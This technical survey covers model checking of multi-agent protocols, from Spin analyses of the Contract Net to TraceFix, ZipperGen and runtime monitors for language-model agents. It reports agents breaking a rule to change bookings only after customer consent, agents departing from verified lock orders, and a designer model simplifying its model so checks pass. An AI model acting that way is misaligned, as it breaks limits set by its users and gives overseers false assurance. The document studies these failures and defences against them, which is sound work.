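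In the third step, each task becomes a Promela process, and each pair of agents that exchange messages gets a channel. Only a few constructs are necessary:

- `mtype` lists the message names.
- `chan c = [0] of { mtype }` declares a channel. The number in square brackets is its capacity, meaning how many messages it can store.
- `c!aBid` sends the message "aBid" on channel c, and `c?aBid` receives it.
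- `proctype` defines a process.
- `if ... fi` contains options, each of which begins with `::`. Spin explores every option whose first statement can execute. `do ... od` does the same repeatedly.
- A label whose name starts with "end" marks a valid end state.

A shortened version of the bidder looks like this:

```
mtype = { announce, aBid, acknowledge, sorry };
chan c = [0] of { mtype };

proctype Bidder() {
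endIdle:
   c?announce;
   if
   :: true -> c!aBid
   :: true -> goto endIdle
   fi;
   c?acknowledge;
   if
   :: c?announce -> c!acknowledge
   :: c?sorry
   fi;
   goto endIdle
}
```

According to the basic Spin manual, a Promela process that reaches a false condition waits until the condition holds. A process also waits at a receive until the right message arrives. On a channel with capacity zero, a sender waits until another process is ready to receive. Spin explores every order in which the processes can take their steps, and if it reaches a deadlock, it saves the run that led there.

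Kansas State University does not expect the last version of agentTool to work with current versions of Spin, so a designer today would have to write the Promela by hand or generate it with another program.

### One manager and three bidders

Lacey and DeLoach use the Contract Net, a well-known protocol for handing out tasks, as their example. Their version has a boss, a manager and three bidders.

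The manager waits in its idle state until the boss sends it a contract. It then announces the task to the bidders, starts a timer and waits. Whenever a bid arrives, it records the bid, acknowledges it and goes back to waiting. When the timer expires, the manager picks a winner, sends it the award and sends "sorry" to the others. After the winner acknowledges the award, the manager reports to the boss and returns to idle.

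A bidder that receives an announcement works out its cost and either bids or returns to idle. If it bids, it waits for the acknowledgement and then for the result.

Spin found a deadlock and returned a run of 58 steps. Most of these are internal, such as moves between states. The run contains only twelve messages:

| No. | Message | Sender and receiver | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | contract | Boss to manager | The manager leaves idle |
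| 2–4 | announce | Manager to bidders 1, 2 and 3 | All three start preparing bids |
| 5 | bid | Bidder 3 to manager | The manager records it |
| 6 | acknowledge | Manager to bidder 3 | Bidder 3 waits for the result |
| 7 | bid | Bidder 2 to manager | The manager records it |
| 8 | acknowledge | Manager to bidder 2 | Bidder 2 waits for the result |
| | (none) | | The timer expires and the manager stops taking bids |
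| 9 | announce, now as the award | Manager to bidder 2 | Bidder 2 has won |
| 10 | sorry | Manager to bidder 3 | Bidder 3 returns to idle |
| 11 | acknowledge | Bidder 2 to manager | Bidder 2 does the task and returns to idle |
| 12 | contract | Manager to boss | The manager returns to idle |

From the boss's point of view, the run has gone well. The boss, the manager and bidders 2 and 3 are all at valid end states, but bidder 1 is not. It received its announcement in message 2 and was still preparing a bid when the timer expired. The manager accepts bids only in its waiting state, so bidder 1 can never deliver its bid and will not respond to later announcements. The variables at the end of the trace show that the manager has bids from bidders 2 and 3 but none from bidder 1.

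An ordinary test could easily miss this, because the task gets done and the only symptom is that one bidder never bids again.

### Repairing both diagrams

Lacey and DeLoach changed the manager to reply "sorry" to any bid that arrives after the timer expires, and changed the bidder to accept "sorry" after a late bid and return to idle. The protocol needs both changes. If only the manager changed, it would try to send "sorry" to a bidder that accepts only an acknowledgement, and with zero-capacity channels the manager would get stuck too.

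They repaired a second fault. If nobody has bid when the timer expires, the original manager cannot pick a winner or leave the state where it evaluates bids. The corrected manager reports to the boss that there is no winner and returns to idle.

The paper does not report a second Spin run on the corrected diagrams. One would have been worthwhile, particularly with a second contract. The boss in the published model issues only one, since otherwise the run could have continued after message 12. Suppose it issues another while bidder 2 is still preparing a late bid for the first. The manager announces the new task to bidder 1 and then tries to announce it to bidder 2. Bidder 2, meanwhile, tries to send its old bid. Each waits for the other to receive, and the "sorry" repair doesn't help, because the manager is partway through its announcements and takes no bids there. (A modeller who adds a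 second contract also has to reset the variables that record who has bid, which the published code never does.)

Each repair creates a new model that needs its own check. Some later methods generate repairs automatically from the counterexample, and others construct protocols that cannot deadlock.

### Modelling choices that hide or create deadlocks

The diagrams leave several decisions to whoever writes the Promela, and some of these determine whether Spin finds the late bid at all.

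How the model handles the timer matters most. In the published model, the condition `timeExpired` is one of the names in the `mtype` list. Promela represents these names as positive numbers and treats any nonzero number as true, so the timer can expire at any moment while the manager waits. With Promela's built-in `timeout` condition instead, no bid could be late, because `timeout` becomes true only when no process in the model can take any other step, which in this protocol is after every bidder has bid or declined. Spin would then find only the run in which nobody bids.

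A free choice can also produce false alarms. In a MaSE diagram, an incoming message takes priority over a guard, so a manager with a bid waiting would handle the bid before the timer. The Promela version has no such priority, so it includes runs in which the manager ignores a waiting bid. The late bid is a real fault, though, because a bidder may still be working out its cost when time runs out.

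A much smaller detail can also hide the deadlock. In the listing above, the bidder first decides to bid (`true`) and then sends the bid. If the modeller shortened `:: true -> c!aBid` to `:: c!aBid`, the bidder could choose to bid only while the manager was ready to receive. After the timer expired, the bidder would always decline, and the deadlock would disappear from the model. The model would be wrong because real bidders cannot know whether the manager is still listening when they decide.

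Channel capacity affects which errors Spin reports. Lacey and DeLoach use zero by default, although MaSE tasks have message queues. Spin would still catch their late bid with buffered channels, since the bidder would post its bid and then wait forever for an acknowledgement. It would miss some other late messages. If bidders that declined sent a refusal and went straight back to idle, Spin would report a bidder stuck on a late refusal at zero capacity. With a buffer, the refusal would sit unread in the channel while every process reached a valid end state, and Spin would report no error. The reference page for Spin (1997) describes a `-q` option that also requires all channels to be empty at the end.

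Buffers can also create deadlocks. Promela's ordinary receive takes only the first message in a channel, so an unwanted message blocks all those behind it. The published model also uses a single channel for messages in both directions between the manager and each bidder. If that channel could store two messages, the manager might send bidder 2 an acknowledgement and then the award. While waiting for a reply, the manager could then receive its own acknowledgement, leaving bidder 2 to wait for it forever. A buffered version needs a separate channel for each direction.

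The check needs at least two bidders. With only one, nobody loses the auction, so the code that tells losers the result never runs. Two bidders are enough to cover an award and a refusal in the same run. The late-bid deadlock also exists with ten bidders, because the extra ones can decline and go back to idle. However, finding no deadlock with three bidders doesn't rule one out with ten.

Finally, the designer decides which states are valid ends. Bidders return to idle instead of finishing, so without an "end" label on the idle state, Spin would report every successful round as a deadlock. Marking too many states is more dangerous. If the point where a bidder sends its bid were also marked as a valid end, Spin would accept the final state of the 58-step run.

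### How quickly the number of states grows

The manager's process has seven states and each bidder's has six, so a system with n bidders has at most 7 × 6ⁿ combinations. If each bidder's channel can store one message, it is either empty or holds one of four messages. This multiplies the count by five for every bidder and raises the limit to 7 × 30ⁿ.

| Bidders | No stored messages | One stored message per channel |
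|---|---|---|
| 1 | 42 | 210 |
| 3 | 1,512 | 189,000 |
| 5 | 54,432 | 170,100,000 |
| 10 | 423,263,232 | about 4 × 10¹⁵ |

Many of these combinations can never occur, so the figures overstate the work. But they also leave out the boss and the variables, and the published model has four true-or-false variables for each bidder. Lacey and DeLoach don't report how many states Spin visited or how long it took. Three bidders should be easy for any computer, but ten could be difficult.

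The Spin manual describes a way to save memory by reducing each visited state to a few bits. Two different states can then look the same, and the search skips one of them, so a search that finds no errors is strong evidence but not proof. When bidders are identical, a checker could save more memory by recording only how many bidders are in each state, not which ones. Ten bidders would then give at most 21,021 combinations instead of 423 million.

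### Walton's dialogue language

Leaving out the agents' reasoning also makes a model smaller. *Model Checking Agent Dialogues* (Walton, 2004) introduced MAP (Multi-Agent dialogue Protocols), a language that specifies what each role may send and receive and calls outside procedures for every decision. In the main example, a seller offers an item and the buyer accepts, rejects or proposes another price, after which the seller has the same options.

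Walton's translator turns MAP into Promela and replaces each decision procedure with a free choice between success and failure, so the search covers both outcomes however complicated the real procedure is. Sending a message in MAP never blocks, and a receiver can take any matching message from its buffer, whatever the order. To reproduce this, the Promela version removes the messages one by one, keeps the first match and puts the rest back, so an unwanted message cannot hold up those behind it.

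Walton checked whether every dialogue ends successfully. An agent whose dialogue failed might still run to the end of its code, which Spin would accept, so the translator adds a final statement that blocks if anything has failed. Failures then show up as deadlocks. The buyer and seller could also haggle forever, so Walton limited the negotiation to 50 cycles to keep the model small enough for a computer with 1 GB of memory. The result therefore doesn't cover longer negotiations.

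The check found one problem. The seller gets its opening price from a procedure called getValue, which Walton had assumed would always return a value. The translation allowed it to fail, in which case the seller stops and the buyer times out. Walton then added a type of procedure to MAP that cannot fail, and the protocol passed. This fixes the problem only if the real procedure cannot fail either. If it reads the price from a database that is sometimes offline, the system still has the fault, but the model no longer shows it.

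Walton reports that model checking found problems in these protocols that simulation had missed, but doesn't say how many. Because the method treats decisions as free choices, it can show that a negotiation ends but not, for example, that the sale goes through whenever the buyer can afford the seller's lowest price.

### Temporal claims in MABLE

*Model Checking for Multiagent Systems* (Wooldridge, Huget and colleagues, 2006) keeps the agents' reasoning in the model. Its language, MABLE, resembles C but gives each agent beliefs, desires and intentions. A compiler translates the agents into Promela and the designer's claims about them into temporal logic, and Spin checks whether the agents satisfy the claims. A claim can mention beliefs, such as "whenever agent 1 tells agent 2 that a is 10, agent 1 believes it". Beliefs enlarge the state space, so the compiler generates nested beliefs (beliefs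 about another agent's beliefs) only where the program needs them.

Designers can also define what each type of message means, including a condition that must hold before an agent sends it. Such a condition can cause an agent to get stuck. For example, an agent that may only send what it believes will wait forever if it never comes to believe the content of its next message.

The MABLE version of the Contract Net has one manager and two bidders and takes about 250 lines. The bidders must answer, and the manager waits for both without a timer, so no bid can arrive late. Wooldridge and colleagues checked that an advertised task eventually goes to some agent and that an agent eventually performs it for a different reward. They report that each claim took about six minutes to verify on a 500 MHz PC.

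The printed program still contains a deadlock. If both bidders accept the task, the manager sends a message only to the winner, and the loser waits for one that never comes. Neither claim covers this. The first claim also looks false for runs in which both bidders refuse, since nobody then gets the task, though the program that ran may have differed from the printed one. The second claim holds whatever the bidders ask for, because it compares the reward with a variable that the selection function sets to 65,535 before it reads any bid.

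A designer should therefore run the plain deadlock check before checking any claims, and test each claim on a model that ought to violate it. Wooldridge and colleagues tested the claim about agent 1's belief this way. They deleted the line that gives the agent this belief, let it send messages unconditionally, and found that the claim failed.

### Yolum's analysis of commitments

*Design time analysis of multiagent protocols* (Yolum, 2007) analyzes the commitments between agents instead of searching through states. A commitment is one agent's obligation to another to bring something about. In the Contract Net, the call for proposals commits the manager to answer anyone who sends a proposal, and a proposal commits the participant to deliver a result if the manager accepts it. The agent that made a commitment can discharge it by doing what it promised, cancel it, or delegate it to another agent.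 The agent it was made to can release the other from it or assign the benefit to a third agent. The protocol designer decides which of these operations are available for each commitment.

A protocol ends properly when no active commitments remain. Yolum calls a protocol progressive if every state with active commitments allows an action that leads to a different state, which rules out deadlock. A progressive protocol can still loop forever, for example if two participants can only delegate a task back and forth. An effectively progressive protocol also has no cycle without an exit.

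To test for deadlocks, a program draws a node for every commitment and an arrow for every operation. Arrows for delegating or assigning lead to another commitment, and arrows for discharging, cancelling or releasing lead to exits. The protocol passes if every commitment has a path to an exit. The search takes time proportional to the number of arrows, so it stays fast for large protocols. The published procedure ignores neighbours it has already visited, so it can fail to mark a commitment that has a path to an exit. Searching backwards from the exits avoids this.

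The Contract Net passes this check but fails a stricter one that Yolum defines, fault tolerance, which requires two independent routes from every commitment to its discharge. The manager can discharge its commitment to reply only by replying, so if it cannot reply, the participant is stuck. A further check detects pairs of conflicting commitments that no one can cancel or release, such as a promise to send a proposal and a promise not to send it.

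In these terms, the late bid that Spin found is a broken commitment. The manager owes every bidder an answer, but after the timer expires it has no way to give one. Yolum's test would not find this because it checks only that the protocol includes a reply, not that the manager can still send it at that point in a run.

### Timing faults in shared memory

Timing can also cause agents to produce wrong results even when none of them gets stuck. This matters especially for language-model agents, which often share a memory and may take seconds or minutes to generate an output from what they read there. The 2026 conference paper *Position* argues that many failures attributed to poor coordination or communication in these systems are actually timing faults.

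*Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) gives an example in which an agent reads that a trip starts on 14 June and begins to draft a flight booking. Meanwhile, the user changes the date to 21 June through another agent. The first agent then books the flight for 14 June. Every agent finishes normally, so a deadlock check would not catch the error.

Khan defines this fault, stale generation, over a log of operations. Operation i reads a memory cell and later commits its own output. The fault occurs if an operation j by a different agent writes to the same cell in between, so that

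read time of i < write time of j < write time of i,

and the value that i read differs from the value that j wrote. Khan wrote this and three other definitions in TLA+, a specification language with its own model checker, TLC, and had TLC search for examples. Very small models were enough for all four:

| Fault | What happens | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Stale generation | An agent acts on a value that another agent has since changed | 5 states, two agents |
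| Phantom tool | Someone removes a tool after an agent has decided to use it | 4 states, two agents |
| Causal cascade | An output remains in place after the system has withdrawn an earlier output that it relied on | 2 operations |
| Tool-effect reordering | An agent's actions take effect in a different order from the one it intended | 3 states, one agent |

As with the late bid, a fault in a small model also exists in larger ones, but finding no faults in a small model does not rule them out in larger ones. Khan's largest complete search, on a related model with two agents and one memory cell, covered about 9.3 million states in 38 seconds. With three agents, the searches covered more than 150 million states in ten minutes without finishing.

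Less evidence exists on how often such faults occur in practice. Khan reproduced one real case, in which deer-flow, an agent application from ByteDance, silently lost an update to its shared data. In trials with real language models, stale generation appeared in 1%, 35% and 100% of sessions for three kinds of work, but Khan designed the 1% and 100% tasks to produce those results. The definition of stale generation also includes harmless cases. Fresh data would have changed the agent's decision in 0% to 100% of flagged sessions, depending on the agent's role.

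One remedy is to lock a memory cell while an agent works with it. Khan proved that a program with such locks prevents stale generation, but it can use up to 2.3 times as many tokens (the units of text that a model processes). The proofs don't cover liveness, the guarantee that agents eventually make progress, and locks are a classic cause of deadlock. If two agents each lock one cell and then need the other's, both wait forever. Requiring all agents to take their locks in the same order prevents this.

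## Repairing a protocol and keeping running agents to it

Lacey and DeLoach repaired the Contract Net by hand, and every such repair needs a new check. A program can do this work instead, editing and rechecking the protocol until the checker finds no more faults. Alternatively, designers can write the protocol in a language that cannot express a deadlock. Either way, the running agents still have to follow the protocol, which language-model agents often fail to do.

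### Check and repair in TraceFix

Xia, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TraceFix*, automated the loop for language-model agents. Their system, TraceFix, starts from a description of the task in ordinary prose, and a language model (Claude Opus 4.6 in their tests) does the design work:

1. The model writes a topology, which lists the agents, the shared resources (locks, and counters for things like a stock of samples) and the channels. Each channel has a sender, a receiver and a set of permitted message names.
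2. A program runs static consistency checks on the topology, for example to find a channel that leads to an undeclared agent.
3. The model writes a process for each agent in PlusCal, a notation that resembles pseudocode and translates automatically into TLA+. Where an agent will have to use judgement, such as whether to approve a draft, the process contains an `either ... or` choice.
4. The model checker TLC explores every order of steps and both branches of every choice. If it finds a violation, it returns the run that leads there.
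5. The model reads that run, edits the PlusCal processes and returns to step 4. It doesn't change the topology.

TLC checks that the agents never deadlock, that no two agents hold the same lock, that no agent finishes while holding a lock, and that no channel contains unread messages once every agent has finished. The last check would catch a late refusal left unread in a buffer, which Spin accepts by default.

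TLC doesn't check liveness here, so a protocol that loops forever can pass. Xia and colleagues left this check out deliberately, because many workflows let a reviewer reject a draft any number of times, and a check for guaranteed termination would fail all of them. A fairness assumption, such as that the reviewer eventually approves, would let these workflows pass and still catch other endless loops, but somebody would have to decide which assumption is reasonable for each loop.

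The test set contains 48 tasks that the researchers wrote themselves. It covers 16 scenarios, from shared code to semiconductor manufacturing, at three levels of difficulty and with three to seven agents.

| Difficulty | Tasks | Passed the first check | Needed repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 16 | 14 | 2 |
| Medium | 16 | 12 | 4 |
| Hard | 16 | 4 | 12 |

All 18 protocols that failed at first passed within four repairs, and 11 needed only one. The nine tasks that involve locks but no messages all passed on the first attempt, because the model applied the standard remedy of taking locks in a fixed order. Most of the problems came from messages. Of the 29 repair attempts, 20 addressed deadlocks, five addressed searches that ran out of time, three addressed PlusCal syntax errors and one addressed unread messages.

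Most checks took less than a second and none took more than a minute, even for the largest protocol, which has 7.7 million states. The design work took about ten minutes and cost about $4.33 per task.

Despite the perfect final score, TLC sometimes checked a simpler protocol than the one that runs. When a search ran out of time, the model lowered the limit on stored messages or simplified the retries in the PlusCal version, while the real system kept its full retry behaviour. This seems to have happened with one of the hard manufacturing tasks. When the researchers later rechecked it at the default limit of three messages per channel, the search didn't finish in five minutes, so the earlier pass presumably came from a smaller limit or a simplified PlusCal version. Four other message-heavy tasks passed with limits of three, five and seven.

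### Two deadlocks that recur

Seven of the 20 deadlock repairs dealt with agents that choose what to wait for before they know what has arrived. In PlusCal, each label starts a new step. Suppose the chair's agent needs a review from either of two reviewers:

```
wait:   either
first:     receive(fromReviewer1);
        or
second:    receive(fromReviewer2);
        end either;
```

The agent picks a branch in the step `wait` and looks for a message only in the next step. If it picks `first` and only the second reviewer ever answers, it waits forever. Deleting the two inner labels fixes this, because the choice and the receive then happen in one step and the agent can take only a branch whose message has arrived.

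This repair works only if the running agent can also listen to both channels at once. If its tools make it wait on one named channel at a time, it still has to choose a channel before a message arrives, and the system can still deadlock even though the model no longer does. The modeller therefore has to know which version matches the running agent. For the Contract Net bidder, it was the one in which the choice comes first.

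Another six repairs dealt with a central agent that stops too early. In the largest task, seven agents write a survey paper. TLC found a deadlock after 97 steps:

- The data analyst answers one request from each of the four researchers and finishes.
- The reviewer asks the fourth researcher to revise a section.
- The researcher asks the analyst for new figures and waits for an answer that will never come.
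- The reviewer waits for the revised section, and the editor waits for the reviewer.

The model rewrote the analyst to accept requests in any order and to keep a "done" flag for each researcher instead of counting requests. The reviewer had a similar fault and needed a second repair, after which the full search found no violations. The late bid in the Contract Net has the same cause, because the manager there also stops listening too early. Failed tool calls make this fault more likely, because an agent often sends an extra message when it retries.

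### Projecting one workflow onto each agent

Both of these deadlocks arise because the designer writes each agent's process separately and the processes don't fit together. Bollig, Függer and Nowak (2026), in *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts*, avoid this by having the designer write a single workflow for all the agents. The designer writes it in a text version of message sequence charts, which show each agent as a vertical line and each message as an arrow between two lines. The language adds conditionals and loops to these charts and is implemented in a Python program called ZipperGen. A program then derives each agent's process from the workflow, a step called projection.

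A local action in this language can be a model call, a tool call or a human decision. The language treats all three as black boxes that take inputs and return outputs of a stated type. Every conditional and loop has an owner, the one agent that decides which branch to take or whether to repeat.

To obtain the process for agent A, the program goes through the workflow and applies these rules:

| Part of the workflow | What A's process contains |
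|---|---|
| A message from X to Y | A send if A is X, a receive if A is Y, otherwise nothing |
| An action by X | The action if A is X, otherwise nothing |
| P followed by Q | A's part of P, followed by A's part of Q |
| A conditional or loop owned by B, if A is B | A tests the condition, sends the outcome to every other agent that has a part in the construct, and continues with its own part |
| A conditional or loop owned by B, if A is another agent with a part in it | A waits for the outcome from B and continues with its own part of that branch |
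| A conditional or loop in which A has no part | Nothing |

In an invented example, the chair's agent drafts a decision on a paper and asks a reviewer for a second opinion if it is unsure. The variable `comment` starts as "none".

```
act Chair: (draft, unsure) = draft_decision(paper)
if unsure @ Chair then
    msg Chair(draft) -> Reviewer(draft)
    act Reviewer: comment = second_opinion(draft)
    msg Reviewer(comment) -> Chair(comment)
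else
    (nothing)
act Chair: decision = finalise(draft, comment)
msg Chair(decision) -> Author(decision)
```

Projection gives three processes:

| Chair's agent | Reviewer's agent | Author's agent |
|---|---|---|
| Draft a decision | | |
| If unsure, send "yes" and the draft to the reviewer, then wait for the comment | Wait for "yes" or "no"; after "yes", wait for the draft, write a comment and send it | |
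| If sure, send "no" to the reviewer | After "no", do nothing | |
| Finalise the decision and send it to the author | | Wait for the decision |

The designer never wrote the "yes" and "no" messages. Without them, the reviewer's agent could not tell whether a draft was coming, and it would wait forever whenever the chair's agent was sure. The author's agent has no part in either branch and gets neither message.

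Each message in the workflow becomes one send and one receive, and both agents know which branch they are in. All agents go through the workflow in the same order. A workflow cannot describe a design in which the review manager and the chair's agent each wait for the other's message before sending their own, because one of the two messages has to come first in the text. Bollig and his co-authors proved that any partial run of the projected processes can continue to a complete one, and checked the proof in the proof assistant Lean.

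No state search is necessary, so state explosion isn't a problem. The combined size of the projected processes grows at most in proportion to the length of the workflow times the number of agents. The drawbacks are some extra messages and less freedom for the designer.

### What projection excludes

The language has no timeouts, and the proof assumes that every action returns and every loop ends. If a model call never returns, the agents that need its result wait forever. This doesn't contradict the theorem, because the run could still finish if the call returned, but to a user the run would look stuck.

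The Contract Net from the previous section therefore cannot be written in this language, because its manager stops taking bids when a timer expires. In a ZipperGen version, the manager would wait for every bidder to bid or decline. No bid could be late, but one silent bidder would hold up the whole auction. A programmer could put a time limit inside the action that computes the bid, so it returns "no bid" after a minute. This handles slow model calls but not crashed agents. Bollig and colleagues leave a proper treatment of timeouts to future work. Their theory also covers only runs that end, so it excludes bidders that return to idle and serve new contracts indefinitely.

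A deadlock-free workflow can also produce wrong results. ZipperGen lets a language model write a workflow while the system is running, and rejects the workflow if it breaks the rules of the workflow language. In a small test, six older models each had ten trials at splitting an arithmetic calculation among three calculator agents. GPT-4.1 produced a valid workflow on the first attempt in all ten trials, and all ran to the end, but four gave the wrong answer because they misapplied the rule for division by zero. Three of the other models never produced a valid workflow, even with eight attempts per trial.

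### Session types and choreographies

Projection comes from older work on programming languages. A session type describes the messages on a channel in order, such as "send a paper, receive a review, end", and a type checker rejects a program that departs from it. Multiparty session types extend this to several participants. The designer writes one global type for the whole conversation, and projection gives each participant a local type to check its program against. ZipperGen instead produces the programs themselves.

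Unlike ZipperGen's projection, projection of session types can fail. The usual rules require a participant that isn't informed of a choice to behave the same way in every branch. The reviewer's agent in the example above breaks this rule, since it receives a draft in one branch and nothing in the other. With session types, the designer would have to add a message telling the agent which branch was chosen, whereas ZipperGen adds one automatically. ZipperGen does this even when an agent could work out the branch from the ordinary messages, so its protocols can include unnecessary messages.

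Choreographic programming, which also derives each participant's program from a global one, is closer to ZipperGen. *A Principled Approach to Concurrency, Nondeterminism, and Asynchrony in Choreographies* (2026) proves that systems derived this way are deadlock-free if the global program is well formed and can be projected. These methods cover only the messages. According to the survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), no general framework yet exists for verifying multi-agent systems of arbitrary structure, but checking their message protocols is a tractable part of the problem.

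### Four ways to run a checked protocol

ZipperGen runs the projected processes as ordinary code and calls the language model only for the actions. TraceFix gives the agents more freedom. It copies each verified PlusCal process into the instructions of the agent concerned and relies on the language model to follow it. Xia and colleagues compared four ways of running the agents:

- **Topology-monitored:** a monitor rejects any operation on a channel or lock that the topology doesn't allow. The order of steps depends on the instructions.
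- **Prompt-only:** the agents have the same tools and instructions based on the protocol, but nothing checks their operations against the topology.
- **Mediator-enforced:** a central program carries out all channel and lock operations for the agents, so they cannot break the rules.
- **Chat-only:** the agents share a chat room and have no channels, locks or protocol.

Each architecture ran all 48 tasks with simulated tools, with zero, one or two deliberate tool failures and three repetitions, for a total of 432 runs. The results for the model gpt-5-mini were:

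| Architecture | Runs that ended in deadlock or livelock | Average share of objectives met | Runs that met every objective | Tool calls that hit a resource in use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mediator-enforced | 4.5% | 78.4% | 44.7% | 1.9% |
| Topology-monitored | 8.8% | 89.4% | 81.5% | 3.2% |
| Prompt-only | 21.1% | 86.2% | 69.7% | 7.3% |
| Chat-only | 32.6% | 75.0% | 29.3% | 61.2% |

The mediator had the fewest deadlocks but completed all its objectives in fewer than half of its runs. Agents under the mediator cannot work around unexpected tool call failures, so they often leave the last few objectives unfinished. A team that compared only deadlocks would pick the mediator, which would be the wrong choice for most purposes.

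With a weaker model, gpt-5-nano, average completion fell by about 15 percentage points for the monitored and mediated systems and by 30 to 36 points for the prompt-only and chat-only systems. Xia and colleagues credit the verified protocol with limiting the loss, but enforcement seems to have mattered more, because the prompt-only agents had instructions based on the same protocol and still lost about as much as the chat-only agents.

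To measure the model checking's contribution separately, the researchers took 15 tasks and ran two versions of each protocol under the topology monitor, one that had failed TLC's check and one that had passed. Deadlock or livelock fell from 31.1% of runs to 14.1%, and average completion rose from 72.6% to 82.1%. The difference was smallest when no tools failed, which makes sense because the faults TLC finds are often in the retry steps. It was large for protocols that had failed because of a deadlock, but the results were mixed where TLC had run out of time, perhaps because the simplified protocols had lost some of what the task required.

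One of the 15 tasks shows why testing isn't a good substitute for the check. The unverified version could deadlock, with the developer's agent holding the code repository while waiting for the build server and the build agent holding the server while waiting for the repository. The reviewer's agent could also stop too early. None of the nine test runs deadlocked, but the unverified version met only 79.2% of objectives with one tool failure and 70.8% with two, while the verified version met 100% throughout. Without tool failures, both versions met 100%, so a developer who tested only with working tools would have seen no difference.

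### Why some monitored runs still got stuck

The topology monitor checks each operation separately for whether the channel or lock exists, whether this agent may use it, and whether the message name is allowed. It therefore accepts any sequence of permitted operations, while the verified process allows far fewer sequences.

Suppose two agents both need the paper database and the review file, and the protocol requires each to lock the database first. One agent locks the review file first instead. The monitor accepts this because the agent is allowed to use both. Meanwhile the other agent has locked the database. Each now waits for the lock the other holds, although TLC has shown that the protocol as written cannot deadlock.

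Xia and colleagues attribute the remaining 8.8% to such departures from the verified order. Some of these runs may have a different cause, because the figure includes livelocks, which TLC didn't check for. Agents could in principle follow a verified protocol exactly and still loop without making progress.

The obvious remedy is to give each agent a program counter that records the step it has reached, so that the monitor can reject a step taken out of order. Xia and colleagues call this the most immediate next step. However, the mediator's results suggest a risk that an agent allowed to take only the next step in its process will get stuck if that step fails, unless the process includes a branch for the failure.

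*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) tries a similar kind of enforcement on single agents. The developer specifies the states in which each tool is legal and the state it leads to. On every turn, the library offers the language model only the tools that are legal in the current state and blocks any other call before it takes effect. When the developer defines an agent, the library also checks that every state is reachable and that a final state can be reached from each. Agentproof performs one of these two checks on workflow graphs but lacks the other.

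The experiment used 50 airline customer-service tasks. The agent may change a booking only after the customer says "yes", and the simulated customers were told to push back the first time the agent asked. An ordinary agent with this rule in its instructions broke it in 13 of the 50 tasks with GPT-4.1 and in 29 of 128 runs with Claude Haiku 5.5. The Concordat agent never broke it, but that was guaranteed because the same keyword test determined both what the agent could do and what counted as a violation. The test would also accept "yes, but not that one". Enforcement had little effect on task completion. With GPT-4.1, the Concordat agent completed 22 tasks and the ordinary agent 20. With Haiku, they completed 105 and 112 runs. Neither difference was statistically significant.

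Haiku's lower score came mostly from blocked agents that gave up and transferred the customer to a human. Sikaroudi then added three sentences to the instructions, telling the agent to explain that it needs a clear "yes" and to ask again. In the later GPT-4.1 runs, the Concordat agent transferred fewer customers than the ordinary one (7 versus 11). Because the model also changed, it is hard to say how much the new instructions helped. Concordat's protocols cover only one agent at a time, so the library cannot yet prevent deadlocks between agents.

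Even agents that take every step in order can act on old information. *Causal Past Logic for Runtime Verification of Distributed LLM Agent Workflows* (Bollig, 2026) extends ZipperGen with conditions about what an agent has learned so far. In the main example, an agent may merge a code change only if the latest test result it knows about is a pass for that version, not an older one. Each agent evaluates the condition from information carried by the messages it has received, so no central log is necessary. But if a later test has failed and the report hasn't reached the agent, the condition still holds and the agent merges the change.

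### Model checking BDI programs

The gap between model and program is narrower for BDI agents, because ordinary code chooses their plans and a model checker can explore that code. Researchers developed this approach in the 2000s, mainly for AgentSpeak, a BDI language in which a program consists of initial beliefs and plans.

In *Verifying Multi-Agent Programs by Model Checking*, Bordini, Fisher and colleagues automatically translated AgentSpeak programs in two ways, one of which produces Promela for Spin. This translation stores the agent's beliefs, pending events, incoming messages and active plans in Promela channels, which serve as lists, and turns each plan into a procedure. A loop repeats the agent's reasoning cycle, in which the agent reads a message, updates its beliefs, chooses a plan for the next event, and carries out one step of an active plan. Spin explores every order in which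 the agents can take these four actions.

The programmer has to set limits on the number of beliefs, events, messages and active plans, and the check stops with an error if an agent exceeds one. The programmer also has to write a model of the environment in Promela. The other translation produces Java for Java PathFinder, a model checker that explores every path through a compiled Java program. This translation needs few such limits and could in principle include other Java code that the agents use.

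Properties can refer to an agent's beliefs, desires and intentions, and the translation turns each of these into a lookup. An agent believes something if that thing is on its list of beliefs. It intends a goal if the goal belongs to one of its active or suspended plans. It desires a goal if it intends that goal or has a request for it among its pending events.

In the test program, one robot collects rubbish on a five-by-five grid and takes it to a second robot, which burns it. One property required that whenever the first robot believes there is rubbish at its position, there will eventually be rubbish at the second robot's position. This was false because the second robot can burn the last piece while the first is still there and hasn't yet updated its beliefs. The program was fine, but the property didn't express the intended requirement.

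For another property, Spin took about 66 seconds and Java PathFinder nearly 19 hours. With the rubbish in fixed places, Spin took about 5 seconds and Java PathFinder about 77. Bordini and colleagues used an old version of Java PathFinder and expected a specialised version to be at least ten times faster.

Verifying programs in a new agent language used to require a new translation of beliefs and goals. *A Flexible Framework for Verifying Agent Programs* (Dennis, Farwer and colleagues, 2008) replaces these translations with a shared library, the Agent Infrastructure Layer, from which developers can build an interpreter for each language. The accompanying model checker, Agent Java PathFinder (AJPF), runs the agent's program in that interpreter. The same property language works for every agent language, and a single check can include agents written in different languages. AJPF examines the agents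 only at the end of each reasoning cycle. This reduces the number of states, but AJPF misses errors that appear only within a cycle.

In *Model Checking AORTA*, Jensen (2015) added an organisation to such agents using AORTA, a component that lets an agent reason about roles and obligations, such as an editor's duty to finish the abstract before the first draft is due. In the example, Alice edits a paper and Bob writes sections of it. The system has only 251 states, but AJPF took about ten minutes to generate them, partly because it ran the full AORTA component in every cycle. AJPF confirmed that the paper eventually gets written, and correctly rejected the claim that Alice eventually becomes a writer.

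Jensen could have made the check faster by rewriting AORTA's rules with the shared library, but the results would then have applied to the rewritten version, which might differ from the real one. Spin's speed on the cleaning robots has a similar drawback, since the result depends on a correct translation into Promela.

AJPF is still available, now as part of *The MCAPL Framework* (2024) from the University of Manchester. The 2024 release includes the agent languages Gwendolen and GOAL, and the project's code repository, MCAPL, also lists support for BDI agents written in Python. AJPF is built on Java PathFinder, which needs regular work to keep up with new versions of Java. Google Summer of Code's *The JPF team* (2024) lists a completed student project to support Java 17.

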